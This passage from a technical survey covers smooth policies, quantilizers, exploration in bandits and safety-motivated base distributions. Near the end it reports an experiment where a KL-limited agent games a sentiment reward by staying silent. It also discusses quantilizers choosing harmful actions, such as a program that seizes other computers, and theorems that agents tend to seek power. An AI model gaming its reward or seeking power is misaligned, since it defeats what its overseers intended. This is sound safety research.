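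Every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. The *smoothed* equilibria in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) also have no cap on the probability of any one action. Poor actions keep a small probability in these equilibria, which goes to zero as the smoothing does.

### Whether real players are smooth

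Daskalakis and colleagues give two reasons to take smooth equilibrium seriously as a model of behaviour. First, economists have long used the logit to describe how people choose, and logit responses are smooth. Second, they cite the computer scientist Kamal Jain in arguing that real players can't be expected to reach an equilibrium that no efficient algorithm finds.

The argument from the logit is weaker than it looks. If a player has ten actions and λ is above ln 10 (about 2.3), the corresponding σ is below 0.1 and the cap on each action's probability is above 1, so smoothness rules out no strategies. Logit players also need not be in smooth equilibrium at the corresponding σ. The player who takes the good action with probability 0.36 could gain 0.14 by switching to the best 0.2-smooth strategy, and satisfies the weak version only if σ is at least 0.28.

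The computational argument counts against Nash equilibrium as a general prediction. It gives less support to smooth equilibrium, because the known algorithms for general games are also far too slow to run at σ = ε = 0.1. Players might still reach a smooth equilibrium through a simpler process, as the learners in zero-sum games do.

Laboratory evidence favours relaxing Nash equilibrium in some way. Gui and Taşkesen (2025), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, review experiments going back to 1960 in which people depart systematically from Nash equilibrium. In a 1987 experiment by Barry O'Neill, for example, the average frequencies of play were close to equilibrium, but individual players differed widely. Quantal response often fits such data well, although the fit depends on choosing the right error distribution. These experiments did not test for a cap on the probability of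 any one action.

The strong version makes testable predictions. If a player has ten actions with different expected payoffs and σ = 0.2, the player should take the best two equally often and never take the third. Only the ranking of the payoffs should matter, not their size. Both predictions seem unlikely to hold exactly. Someone who sees a prize in one of ten open boxes will take it every time, not half the time, and people may choose more carefully when more is at stake. Gui and Taşkesen cite a 2001 study by Goeree and Holt in which changing the size and structure of payoffs led to systematic departures from standard predictions.

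The weak version is easier to defend because it doesn't require players to randomise. They only have to do at least as well as the best smooth strategy, so the person can take the prize every time. The weak version is better understood as a minimum standard of competence, like smooth regret, than as a description of how people choose.

Gui and Taşkesen propose a different relaxation. In their example, a retailer sees the profit only at the price it charged, so it can learn from past data how uncertain the profit is at each price, but not how the errors at different prices are related. In their model, the player assumes whichever relationship makes the best action look most profitable on average, and then chooses as in quantal response. Ordinary quantal response and Nash equilibrium are special cases.

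One set of beliefs in this model also leads to the same play as the cap. Suppose a player with ten actions believes that each works half the time and is useless otherwise. Under the most optimistic assumption, the second-best action works exactly when the best one doesn't, so the player takes each of these two half the time, which is the best 0.2-smooth response. This is a possible reason to obey a cap, but only for a player with a very particular kind of uncertainty.

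### Randomising the payoffs instead

Smoothed analysis can also add random noise to the game's payoffs without limiting the players' strategies. This keeps the full Nash equilibrium condition, but finding an equilibrium of a two-player game remains PPAD-hard even when the noise in each payoff is of constant size.

In *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation*, Attias, Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) asked whether noise at least speeds up the exponential-time algorithms. They assumed that for any fixed strategies, the players' payoffs from all their possible actions have a joint probability density of at most M^(mn), which limits how concentrated the payoffs can be around any particular values. Subtracting a small random amount from each action's payoff is one way to satisfy this assumption.

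Their algorithm first guesses which actions each player uses. It then covers the possible strategies with a coarse grid and discards every grid point that can't be near an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, all the actions that a player uses have the same expected payoff, and no other action has a higher one. A point survives only if this is roughly true there, and random payoffs make such near-ties rare. The algorithm replaces each surviving point with a finer grid and repeats the test. The expected number of payoff calculations is at most

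(1 + ⌈log₂(4m/ε)⌉)·(C·m·M)^(mn)

for some constant C.

The method of Attias and colleagues handles greater precision much better than the algorithms for smooth equilibria do. For two players, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the first factor in its bound from 8 to 14, whereas the same change multiplies an exponent in the algorithms for smooth equilibria by 10,000. However, its bound grows exponentially with the number of actions, n. The method therefore suits games with few actions in which precision matters, while the results on smooth equilibrium concern games with very many actions and a coarse tolerance.

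The bound also depends on the size and structure of the noise. Random costs spread evenly over a range of width 0.01 have a density of 100, so smaller noise makes M larger and the guarantee weaker. If the noise is independent for each entry in the payoff table instead of for each action, an opponent who mixes many actions averages it out. In a two-player game, M then grows like √n, and the bound rises from 2^(O(n)) to n^(O(n)).

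## Whether capping probabilities makes an agent explore

Capping probabilities does not guarantee that an agent explores. Exploring means trying actions whose rewards are uncertain, to find out whether they are better than they look. The cap forces a smooth policy to spread its probability over different actions, but the agent may already know the rewards of all of them.

### What the cap guarantees

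With n actions and a uniform base, a σ-smooth policy uses at least σn actions and has a min-entropy of at least ln(σn). For 100 actions and σ = 0.1, it uses at least ten actions and has a min-entropy of at least 2.3. The agent can meet both bounds with any ten actions, and it may use the same ten forever.

The cap protects a particular action only when the other actions can't absorb all the probability. Together they can hold at most (1 − μ(a))/σ, so

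p(a) ≥ 1 − (1 − μ(a))/σ.

The right-hand side is positive only if σ is above 1 − μ(a). With 100 equally likely actions, σ would have to exceed 0.99, which leaves the policy almost identical to the base distribution. The same formula holds for groups of actions, so at σ = 0.1 the agent is sure to try something from a group only if the group makes up more than 90% of the base distribution.

An uneven base weakens the guarantee further. If one action has a base probability of 0.1 or more, a 0.1-smooth policy can take that action every time.

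Suppose ten of 100 actions always give a reward of 0.5, another ten always give 0.9, and the other eighty give nothing. A learner starts with an estimate of 0.6 for the actions that give 0.5 and 0.4 for all the others. In each round it picks at random from the ten actions with the highest estimates, which is the best 0.1-smooth policy given those estimates. Its estimates for these ten actions soon fall to 0.5, but this is still more than 0.4, so it never tries anything else. The best 0.1-smooth policy receives 0.9 per round, so the learner's smooth regret grows by 0.4 per round forever, even though its policy always obeys the cap.

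### Floors

A floor guarantees data on every action. The simplest method with a floor is ε-greedy, which takes a uniformly random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. In the example, ε = 0.1 gives a 1% chance per round of trying one of the actions that yield 0.9. The learner finds one within 459 rounds with probability 99%. After that it loses 0.076 per round on average, because it keeps taking random actions, which yield only 0.14 on average.

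A designer can also mix any policy with a share ζ of the uniform distribution. If the base is uniform and the original policy is smooth, the mixture is smooth too, so a policy can have both a cap and a floor on each action's probability. The table compares three policies for the 100 actions, before the learner updates its estimates.

| Policy | Highest probability | Lowest probability | Expected tries of the least likely action in 10,000 rounds |
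|---|---|---|---|
| Even choice among the ten that look best | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.901 | 0.001 | 10 |
| Even choice among ten, mixed with 10% uniform | 0.091 | 0.001 | 10 |

Floors increase regret because they make the learner keep trying actions it knows are bad. If a learner explores at random in a share ε of T rounds, it tries each of n actions about εT/n times, and its estimates are off by about √(n/(εT)). Exploration adds at most εT to the regret, and the estimation errors add about √(nT/ε). The two are equal at ε = (n/T)^(1/3), which gives regret of order n^(1/3)·T^(2/3). For 100 actions and a million rounds, this is about 46,000, compared with 10,000 for the best possible rate of √(nT). Zhu and Mineiro also contrast the T^(2/3) rate of ε-greedy methods with the √T rate of SmoothIGW.

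When actions have lasting effects, a floor on their probabilities may need to be combined with periods in which policies stay fixed. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) does this for Markov games, where the players' joint actions determine both their costs and the next state. Each player sees only its own costs and has to estimate the total future cost of every action in every state, so it gives each of its |A| actions a probability of at least ζ/|A|. The players repeat the same policies for a block of episodes, estimate the costs from that block, and then update their policies.

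The floor makes players try every action only in the states they reach, so the theorem also assumes that they reach every state with probability at least κ whenever they all keep to the floor. Over H steps, a player loses at most 2ζH² because of the floor, so setting ζ = ε/(8H²) limits this loss to a quarter of the total error ε that the algorithm allows. With ten steps, ten actions, ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.1, these conditions guarantee only one try of a given action in a given state per 800,000 episodes on average.

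### Why smooth policies are easier to evaluate

The cap does help a learner that already has data. Suppose the records come from the base distribution μ, and someone wants to know how much a different policy p would have earned. Importance weighting multiplies each recorded reward by the density ratio w(a) = p(a)/μ(a) and averages the results. The average is correct in expectation because

Σ μ(a)·w(a)·r(a) = Σ p(a)·r(a),

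where r(a) is the expected reward of action a. The estimate can still be very noisy if a few records have huge weights. For a σ-smooth policy, no weight exceeds 1/σ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the variance of one weighted reward is at most

E_μ[w²] = E_p[w] ≤ 1/σ.

The equality holds because weighting by w turns an average over μ into an average over p. With N records, the standard error is therefore at most √(1/(σN)), and reaching an accuracy of α takes about 1/(σα²) records. For σ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, this is 4,000 records, however many actions there are. For a policy that always takes the same one of a million actions that are equally likely under μ, the formula gives 400 million records at the same accuracy.

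A high-confidence guarantee takes more data, and the amount depends on which property of the weights the proof uses. According to *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026), the usual bounds depend either on the largest weight, as in Hoeffding's inequality, or on the average squared weight, as in Bernstein's. The cap limits both to known values, but the data required grows more slowly under Bernstein's inequality as σ shrinks. For an accuracy of 0.05 with 95% confidence at σ = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 74,000 records and Bernstein's about 30,000. At σ = 0.01, the figures are 7.4 million and 300,000.

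The variance of the weights equals the chi-square divergence, a measure of how far p is from μ. Without a cap, this variance can be infinite even for simple policies, as *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026) points out. For example, it is infinite if μ is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and p is a Gaussian with the same centre and a standard deviation of 1.5. The paper also notes that most theorems in its field assume an upper bound on the variance. A σ-smooth policy always satisfies such a bound for a single decision, since its weights have a variance of at most 1/σ − 1.

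These results assume that the data come from the base distribution. If a 0.1-smooth policy gathers the data and uses only ten of 100 actions, the records contain nothing about the other ninety. A floor on each action's probability ensures that the data cover every action. If the policy that gathers the data gives every action a probability of at least ζ·μ(a), the weights for any σ-smooth policy are at most 1/(σζ), because the cap on that policy keeps its evaluation from relying too heavily on a few records.

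Smoothing can also reduce the need for separate exploration. In the algorithm from *Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions*, each policy spreads its action over an interval, so trying one action provides evidence about every policy whose interval contains it. At each stage, the algorithm picks a distribution over the remaining policies that keeps the variance of every policy's estimate low. It then takes the median of several batch averages, so that a few large weights can't distort the result. Krishnamurthy and colleagues could therefore drop the uniform exploration that earlier algorithms used. The learner still explores because of how the algorithm chooses the distribution, not because of the cap, since a learner that put all its probability on one smoothed policy would obey the same cap and learn nothing about distant actions.

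### Competing with smooth policies without playing one

SmoothIGW competes with smooth policies but plays the action with the lowest estimated loss whenever it rejects a candidate from the base. With γ as before, every action keeps at least 1/(1 + σγ) of its base probability, because estimated gaps are at most 1. SmoothIGW therefore sets a minimum probability for each action but no cap. If σγ = 90 and the estimated losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it plays the action with the lowest estimated loss about 95% of the time.

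This concentration doesn't worsen SmoothIGW's regret, but it makes the records less useful. On a continuous range of actions, a uniform base gives any single point a probability of zero, so the density ratio at the greedy action is undefined and importance weighting fails for every round in which the learner played it. The problem grows over time because γ increases with √T. Finding the greedy action can also be hard, since it requires minimising the estimated loss over the whole range.

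Mark Rucker, Zhu and Mineiro solved both problems in *Infinite Action Contextual Bandits with Reusable Data Exhaust*. Their algorithm, CappedIGW, replaces the lump of probability on one action with a plateau over many. It gives each action a density ratio of

(κ/σ) / (1 + γ·max(0, f̂(a) − β)),

where f̂(a) is the estimated loss. All actions with an estimated loss of at most β share the highest ratio, κ/σ, and the ratio falls gradually for worse actions. The factor κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. When κ = 1, the policy is σ-smooth. Larger values allow more concentration. Rucker and his co-authors never let κ fall below 1, because they see no reason for a learner to be smoother than the policies it competes with.

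With σ = 0.1, σγ = 90 and the same evenly spread losses, CappedIGW with κ = 1 puts about 93% of its probability on the best-looking 9% of actions. Even the worst-looking action has a density ratio of about 0.012, so every record has a usable weight. CappedIGW has both a cap and a floor, and its floor is almost the same as SmoothIGW's.

CappedIGW's regret bound is SmoothIGW's multiplied by the square root of the largest κ allowed. Under the theory, κ can be at most 24, so the bound is at most 4.9 times as large. The main drawback is the extra computation. SmoothIGW needs one draw from the base per round, plus a search for the greedy action. CappedIGW has to estimate β from many draws, and then needs another κ/σ draws on average to pick an action by rejection sampling.

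One method for finding a suitable β has a proven limit on the number of draws it needs, but a second method is much faster in practice. The second method updates a lower and an upper bound on β until it has enough evidence to stop. Rucker and his co-authors compared the two methods on a problem with one narrow interval of good actions.

| σ | Draws to find β, method with a proven limit | Draws to find β, method that stops early |
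|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 942 | 18–24 |
| 0.05 | 13,496 | 123–227 |
| 0.005 | 177,141 | 2,254–2,788 |

The number of draws grows with 1/σ but not with the number of actions. A few thousand evaluations per decision may be acceptable for a small model but require a lot of compute for a large one.

They then ran both algorithms 30 times each on twenty datasets like those in the comparison with CATS. CappedIGW had slightly lower losses on fourteen, had slightly higher losses on one, and tied with SmoothIGW on five. By the 1,000th step, SmoothIGW was playing its greedy action more than 80% of the time, so most of its new records had no usable weight.

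In the last test, the experimenters trained a more complex model on each algorithm's records. Models trained on CappedIGW's records had significantly lower losses on twelve of the twenty datasets. Some of this gain may come from CappedIGW's more varied actions rather than from better importance weights, because the experimenters used the better of two training methods for each set of records, and one of those methods ignores the weights. They also recorded approximate probabilities, treating κ as 1 although it could be as high as 4.

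CappedIGW produced more useful records than SmoothIGW without performing worse during learning. Rucker and his co-authors doubt that this is typical, and suspect it was possible because SmoothIGW left room for improvement. In general, they expect a trade-off between a learner's regret and the value of its records to others.

### Softmax with few actions

Softmax, also called Boltzmann exploration, applies the logit rule to learning by making each action's probability proportional to exp(η × its average reward so far). A fixed η puts both a cap and a floor on each action's probability, but the learner then never stops taking bad actions. Most versions therefore raise η over time, which weakens both limits.

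*Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) shows that raising η too quickly can leave a learner stuck on the worse action, even when there are only two. In the paper's example, one action always pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 with probability slightly above one half and 0 otherwise. Suppose this probability is 0.6, and the learner tries each action once and then sets η = 4·ln t in round t. The better action pays 0 on its first try with probability 0.4. Its average is then 0, and the learner tries it again in round t with probability 1/(1 + t²). These probabilities shrink so fast that there is a 68% chance the learner never tries it again. The learner therefore has about a 27% chance of getting stuck on the worse action, so its expected regret grows by at least 0.027 per round.

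Raising η slowly causes the opposite problem. If the actions' average rewards differ by Δ, η has to grow about as fast as ln(t)/Δ, or the learner takes the worse action too often even when it knows both averages exactly. For any Δ below one half, this is faster than 2·ln t, the rate above which a learner can get stuck. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues conclude that no schedule that only raises η is close to optimal.

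Setting a floor on each action's probability helps only partly. An earlier schedule gives every action a probability of at least 1/t in round t. Over a million rounds, this guarantees only about 14 tries of each action on average. The average regret per round tends to zero, but it can do so extremely slowly.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that softmax doesn't account for how uncertain each average is. Softmax is equivalent to adding noise to each action's score and taking the action with the highest result, as in quantal response. They make the noise for each action proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the learner has tried that action, so actions with few tries keep noisy scores and get more chances. With K actions, the regret is then of order K·ln²(T)/Δ, and the learner doesn't have to know Δ or T in advance.

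*Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) fixes the problem another way, by adding short phases of pure exploration, and achieves a similar rate. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) keeps the softmax form but adjusts its parameters by small gradient steps after each reward, instead of using the averages directly. This learner converges to the best action, so the failure comes from how the usual version updates its probabilities, not from softmax itself.

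### Softmax with many actions

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, prove that ordinary softmax can work well when good actions are plentiful. They assume that each action has its own fixed probability of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise gives 0. They also assume that the share of actions whose probability is within δ of 1 is roughly proportional to δ, as it is when the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The learner tries each of m actions once and then uses softmax with a rising η.

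Its expected regret is of order m + T/m, up to logarithmic factors, which is lowest when m is about √T. For a million rounds and 1,000 actions, m + T/m is about 2,000. A greedy learner, which always takes the action with the highest average, has a guarantee of the same order. In this example, η grows as about 72·ln t, ignoring constants, which is far faster than the rate that can fail with two actions.

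An unlucky start can make the learner stop choosing a good action, but it can still choose other good ones. By a lemma that Overman and Bayati use, an action that pays with probability at least 0.95 has at least a 20% chance that its average never falls below 0.9. If 1,000 actions have payoff probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, about fifty are this good, and about ten or more of those should have averages that never fall below 0.9. If r actions keep averages at least Δ above that of some bad action, softmax gives the bad action a probability of at most e^(−ηΔ)/r. So when the learner doesn't choose the action that looks best, it usually chooses another good one.

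The guarantee depends on good actions being common and weakens as they become rarer. The smooth standard is also demanding when good actions are common. The guarantee doesn't depend on a cap, because softmax can concentrate its probability more and more as η rises. The learner also gets some exploration from its first m rounds, when it tries everything once.

In simulations with ten actions and 1,000 rounds, softmax did worse than Thompson sampling, which accounts for the uncertainty in each action's reward. With 5,000 rounds and more than about 200 actions, the greedy learner and softmax with a high η did better than Thompson sampling, which spent too many rounds on poor actions. These simulations support the explanation, but they kept η fixed, so they don't test the rising schedule in the theorem.

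Overman and Bayati draw an analogy with training language models on problems whose answers a program can check. A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Like softmax, it doesn't track uncertainty. If the model gives a correct answer 5% of the time, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 64 samples is correct, and training can make such answers more common. If only one answer in 100,000 is correct, the chance falls to 0.06%, so training almost never has a correct answer to reinforce.

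Some of the studies they cite support this view, finding that training raised the chance that a single answer is correct but hardly changed the chance of finding a correct answer among many samples. Other studies found that training can extend what a model can solve, depending on the details. Overman and Bayati present the connection only as an analogy. The actions in their setting are independent and have no context, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all its answers and builds each one step by step. GRPO also has no equivalent of the initial round in which the learner tries every action once.

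In another simulation, the learners started with inaccurate information about which actions were good. Softmax with a low η and a penalty for moving away from a reference policy performed worst. The reference policy was based on the inaccurate information, so the penalty made the initial errors harder to correct.

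## Where the base distribution comes from and what depends on it

The cap limits each action's probability relative to the base distribution, so a poor base can rule out the best actions or allow harmful ones. When the cap serves only as a standard for learners or players, harm doesn't matter, and researchers usually choose a uniform base because it is easy to sample from. A designer who wants safety needs a base under which good actions are fairly common and harmful ones very rare. Researchers usually propose deriving one from human behaviour.

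### Common successes and rare harms

Suppose good actions have a proxy reward of 1 and all others have 0. Let g be the base probability of the good actions and k the average hidden harm under the base. A quantilizer with σ = g takes only good actions, so by Taylor's bound its expected reward minus hidden harm is at least 1 − k/g. As long as k is below g, no other σ gives a better guarantee. A base is therefore better when its average harm is smaller relative to its probability of good actions.

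Widening the base distribution makes good actions easier to reach, but it can add harmful ones even faster. The invented figures below are for a difficult engineering task in which each harmful plan does damage of 1.

| Source of plans | Good plans, g | Harmful plans, k | Guaranteed value, 1 − k/g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers who follow the manual exactly | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.90 |
| Engineers working as usual | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.99 |
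| Engineers told to ignore the safety rules | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.50 |

Following the manual removes most harmful plans but an even larger share of good ones. Ignoring the rules makes good plans ten times as common and harmful plans 500 times as common.

The conflict is worst for problems that nobody has solved. A plan that no person would think of has a base probability near zero, whether it would be a breakthrough or a disaster. To reach the breakthrough, the designer has to make σ tiny, which also removes the limit on the disaster.

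### Splitting one action into many

A uniform base depends on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose there are ten actions, only one of them good, and σ = 0.2. A smooth policy can then take the good action at most half the time. One of the bad actions is to wait. If the designer lists 91 different waiting times as separate actions, there are 100 actions, and the cap on each action falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The best smooth policy now earns a tenth as much, even though the good action is the same.

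| List of actions | Base probability of the good action | Most a 0.2-smooth policy can give it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten actions | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| One bad action split into 91 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| The good action split into 91 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Splitting every action into the same number of copies has no effect, because each original action keeps its share of the base.

Continuous actions raise the same problem. If a seller can charge any price from 1 to 100, prices below 10 have probability 0.09 under a base that is uniform in the price and 0.5 under one that is uniform in its logarithm. At σ = 0.2, a smooth policy can charge less than 10 at most 45% of the time under the first base, but it can do so every time under the second.

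This dependence is somewhat justified for a learner. A learner that doesn't know the 91 waiting times are equally useless does have more actions to try, and a uniform base reflects that ignorance. The dependence is harder to defend in a game. Copying an action doesn't change the Nash equilibria, except that players can divide the action's probability among the copies. It does change the smooth equilibria, so a prediction about how people play would depend on how the theorist wrote down the game. The list matters even more for safety, because a designer could make a harmful action look rare by adding harmless variants of other actions, without making it any rarer in practice.

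The base doesn't have to be uniform, though, and the cap on a group of actions depends only on the group's total base probability. If the 91 waiting times together have a base probability of 0.1, the good action can again have a probability of 0.5. But someone then has to decide which actions to group. A base made from the frequencies of people's actions avoids this decision, because those frequencies don't depend on how anyone lists the actions.

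### When a rare action is easy to find

If the rewards have a known structure, a learner can find rare good actions without trying nearly everything, which the case for the smooth standard assumes is impossible. Zhu and Mineiro concede this for linear rewards, where each action has a list of features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. They note that the best smooth policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best action, for instance when the features of the best action are orthogonal to those of all the others.

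Suppose there are a million actions with two features each. One action has features (0, 1), and each of the others has features (x, 0) for some positive x. The true weights are 0 and 1, so the first action gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. Without noise, a learner who knows that rewards are linear can work out both weights by trying the first action once and any other action once, so it earns 999 over 1,000 rounds. Under a uniform base, the best 0.001-smooth policy takes the first action once in 1,000 rounds on average and earns 1, so a learner could match that policy and still miss nearly all of the available reward.

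SmoothIGW would also do badly here. It draws its candidates from the base, so unless its initial estimates happen to favour the special action, it needs about a million rounds on average to try that action. If the base instead gave the special action a probability of 0.5, the best 0.5-smooth policy would take it every time. But choosing such a base requires knowing the structure that the linear learner uses.

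Zhu and Mineiro defend their standard by arguing that structural assumptions are useful in theory but may fail in practice. Suppose the special action gives a reward of only 0.5, and 10,000 of the other actions give 1 for reasons the two features don't capture. The linear learner tries one of the others and has a 99% chance of seeing a reward of 0. If it does, it estimates that all of them give 0 and chooses the special action for a reward of 0.5, whereas the best 0.01-smooth policy gets 1.

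This reply only partly succeeds, because SmoothIGW must also assume that its set of prediction functions contains the true losses, although that set can be much more flexible than a linear model. If there is good evidence that rewards are linear, the designer should use a linear method and judge it against the best action. The smooth standard is better suited to problems where nobody trusts a particular structure.

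### Learning the base from people

A designer rarely knows the true probabilities of people's actions, so they have to train a model to imitate people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a model can be an unsafe base even if the people it imitates are perfectly safe.

Training heavily penalises an imitator for giving a low probability to something people do, but only slightly for giving a small probability to something they never do. Suppose people never take a certain harmful action and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001. After 1,000 human decisions, this imitator is still 37% as likely to have produced those decisions as one that rules the action out. If the imitator is the base distribution, a 0.01-smooth policy can take the action up to 10% of the time, whereas no smooth policy could take it if the base were the human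 distribution.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that could have produced the human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight.

1. Take any program that fits the data so far, and choose some event that has never happened.
2. Add an instruction to maximise the agent's reward once the event occurs. This makes the program longer by some number of bits, Δ.
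3. The new program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
4. The two programs make the same predictions until the event, so no amount of earlier data can change their relative weights.
5. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ) to the person becoming a maximiser.

Cohen and colleagues state the theorem for KL divergence, a softer measure of distance than the cap, but the argument also applies to smooth policies. The imitator gives the maximising policy a weight of 2^(−Δ), so that policy is σ-smooth with respect to the imitator at σ = 2^(−Δ), even if no person would ever follow it. The extra instruction is short when both the reward and the event are simple. More data helps very slowly, because the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

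The theorem doesn't show that every cap fails. If Δ is 20, the maximising policy is guaranteed a weight of about one in a million, and with σ = 0.1 the imitator would have to give that policy far more weight before it became likely. But the theorem sets only a minimum, and nobody knows the actual weight in a trained model. The result is most worrying for designers who make σ very small to get superhuman performance.

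Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. One copy played a student, and an agent trained from the same model played a teacher. The agent got a higher reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The experimenters limited the agent's total KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. With 10 nats, it learned to do this some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as a judge, preferred the original model's conversations to the agent's 85% of the time at 10 nats and 89% at 20.

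A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the base model gives it a probability of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps silent like this in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so they conclude that the imitator had made the behaviour more likely than people do. The experiment supports their account of how an agent can exploit an imitator. It is weaker evidence about a moderate cap, because any 0.1-smooth policy has a KL divergence of at most 2.3 nats. They also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test whether reward-maximising policies tend to be simple, because the silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

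One reply is that Taylor's guarantee holds for whatever base the agent samples from, including an imitator, and the designer can have people review actions drawn from the imitator. The imitator doesn't have to match people exactly. If it is never more than twice as likely as people to take any given harmful action, the limit on harm only doubles. But these reviews cover situations like those in the sample, whereas the theorem is about situations that have never occurred.

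Better imitation may not be possible. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) shows that matching a demonstrator's distribution can be impossible with any number of samples, even when a learner could earn the full reward with none. For example, if every answer to a question is correct, a learner needs no data to answer well, but no finite set of examples reveals which answer a person would choose on questions the examples don't cover. The paper concludes that learners should aim to match the demonstrator's reward instead of the demonstrator's distribution. A quantilizer can't fully adopt this advice, because the reward it can measure leaves out the hidden harm, and it relies on the base distribution to keep that harm rare.

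Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person assigns to it.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary action A | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| Ordinary action B | 0.400 | 0.499 | 0.448 | 0.400 |
| Harmful action | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0 |

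The cautious imitator's probabilities add up to 0.9, and it asks a person for help the remaining 10% of the time. If one of the plausible models is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A policy that obeys the cap relative to the imitator therefore also obeys it relative to the person. If the imitator's initial set of models includes the correct one, the designer can make it as likely as desired that this model stays among the plausible ones.

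A quantilizer could use this base without asking for help very often. At σ = 0.1, it can give each action up to ten times the imitator's probability, so it never has to ask for help if those probabilities add up to at least 0.1. If the models disagree so much that the sum is lower, it must sometimes ask.

The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophes could happen, because all the models might miss the same possibility. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a highly capable agent achieves.

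Even if the imitator is safe, quantilizing may add little. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the generative model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful, and that it requires a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. The first claim is right about the upper limits, since a quantilizer can multiply the probability of any action, good or harmful, by at most 1/σ. But the actual gain and the added harm can differ greatly in size. In the earlier example with a uniform proxy reward, a 0.1-quantilizer gained 0.45 in proxy reward over imitation and added at most 0.045 to the expected harm. The tradeoff becomes bad only when harm is already fairly common under the base distribution.

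The computation required is a stronger objection when σ is small. At σ = 0.001, the agent has to generate about 1,000 candidates to find one in the top 0.1%, and each candidate may be a long plan.

### Measuring the choice in bits

Another objection is that a quantilizer is effectively a maximiser with restricted output. A q-quantilizer performs about as well as a maximiser that can specify its strategy with only log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1, 10 bits for q = 0.001 and 20 bits for q of one in a million. Critics argue that such a maximiser can still be dangerous, since even a short message might persuade someone or start a harmful program. They conclude that a quantilizer is no safer.

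The comparison also has to show that a limited maximiser can match a quantilizer. It can do this with a fixed list of random draws from the base. On average, one in every 1/q draws is in the top share q, so the maximiser can usually find one near the start of the list and specify it by its position. For q = 0.1, a list of 44 draws has a 99% chance of containing one, and specifying a position on that list takes 5.5 bits. This is about 2.2 bits more than log₂(1/q), and the extra bits needed for a 99% chance hardly change as q gets smaller.

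The argument that a quantilizer can match a maximiser limited to n-bit strategies requires a base distribution that favours strategies with short descriptions. Such a base gives every n-bit strategy a probability of at least 2^(−n), up to a constant factor. If q is no larger than this probability, every strategy in the top fraction q of the base is at least as good as the best n-bit strategy, so the quantilizer does at least as well as the maximiser.

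This second step doesn't work for every base. A short program that seizes control of other computers might have a probability of one in a million under a base that gives short programs more probability, but one in a trillion under a base of human actions. A quantilizer with q of one in a million could run the program every time under the first base, but at most once in a million times under the second.

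The first step, drawing a list of actions at random from the base distribution, also gives the maximiser the quantilizer's safety. An action's chance of being on a list of N draws is at most N times its base probability. Averaged over such lists, the expected harm from a maximiser that picks from 44 draws is therefore at most 44 times the expected harm from a single draw. If the list consists of human plans, the maximiser has to choose something that a person might have done.

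The bits argument is therefore right about performance, but equal performance doesn't imply equal danger. It is still a useful warning about small values of q, because twenty bits are enough to pick out one plan in a million. A designer who allows that much choice needs harmful plans to be far rarer than that under the base distribution.

### Power-seeking

Alexander Turner and co-authors proved in 2021 that, in certain environments, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. They call this power-seeking, because an agent with more options can achieve more goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to many other ways of making decisions, including quantilizing.

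Their simplest example comes from Pac-Man. The player can die immediately, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible reward functions, and death is the best outcome in two of them. A maximiser therefore chooses to survive under the other four, because two of the three outcomes involve survival.

The theorem for quantilizers assumes a finite set of outcomes and a uniform base. Suppose a group B contains n copies of a group A, so that the outcomes in A can swap places with each of n separate sets of outcomes in B without changing the overall set of options. Then, for any reward function, across all the ways of reassigning its values to the outcomes, the quantilizer is more likely to choose from B than from A in at least n times as many cases as the reverse. In the game, n is 2 because there are two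 ways of surviving.

| q | Reward functions for which death is more likely | Equally likely | Reward functions for which survival is more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
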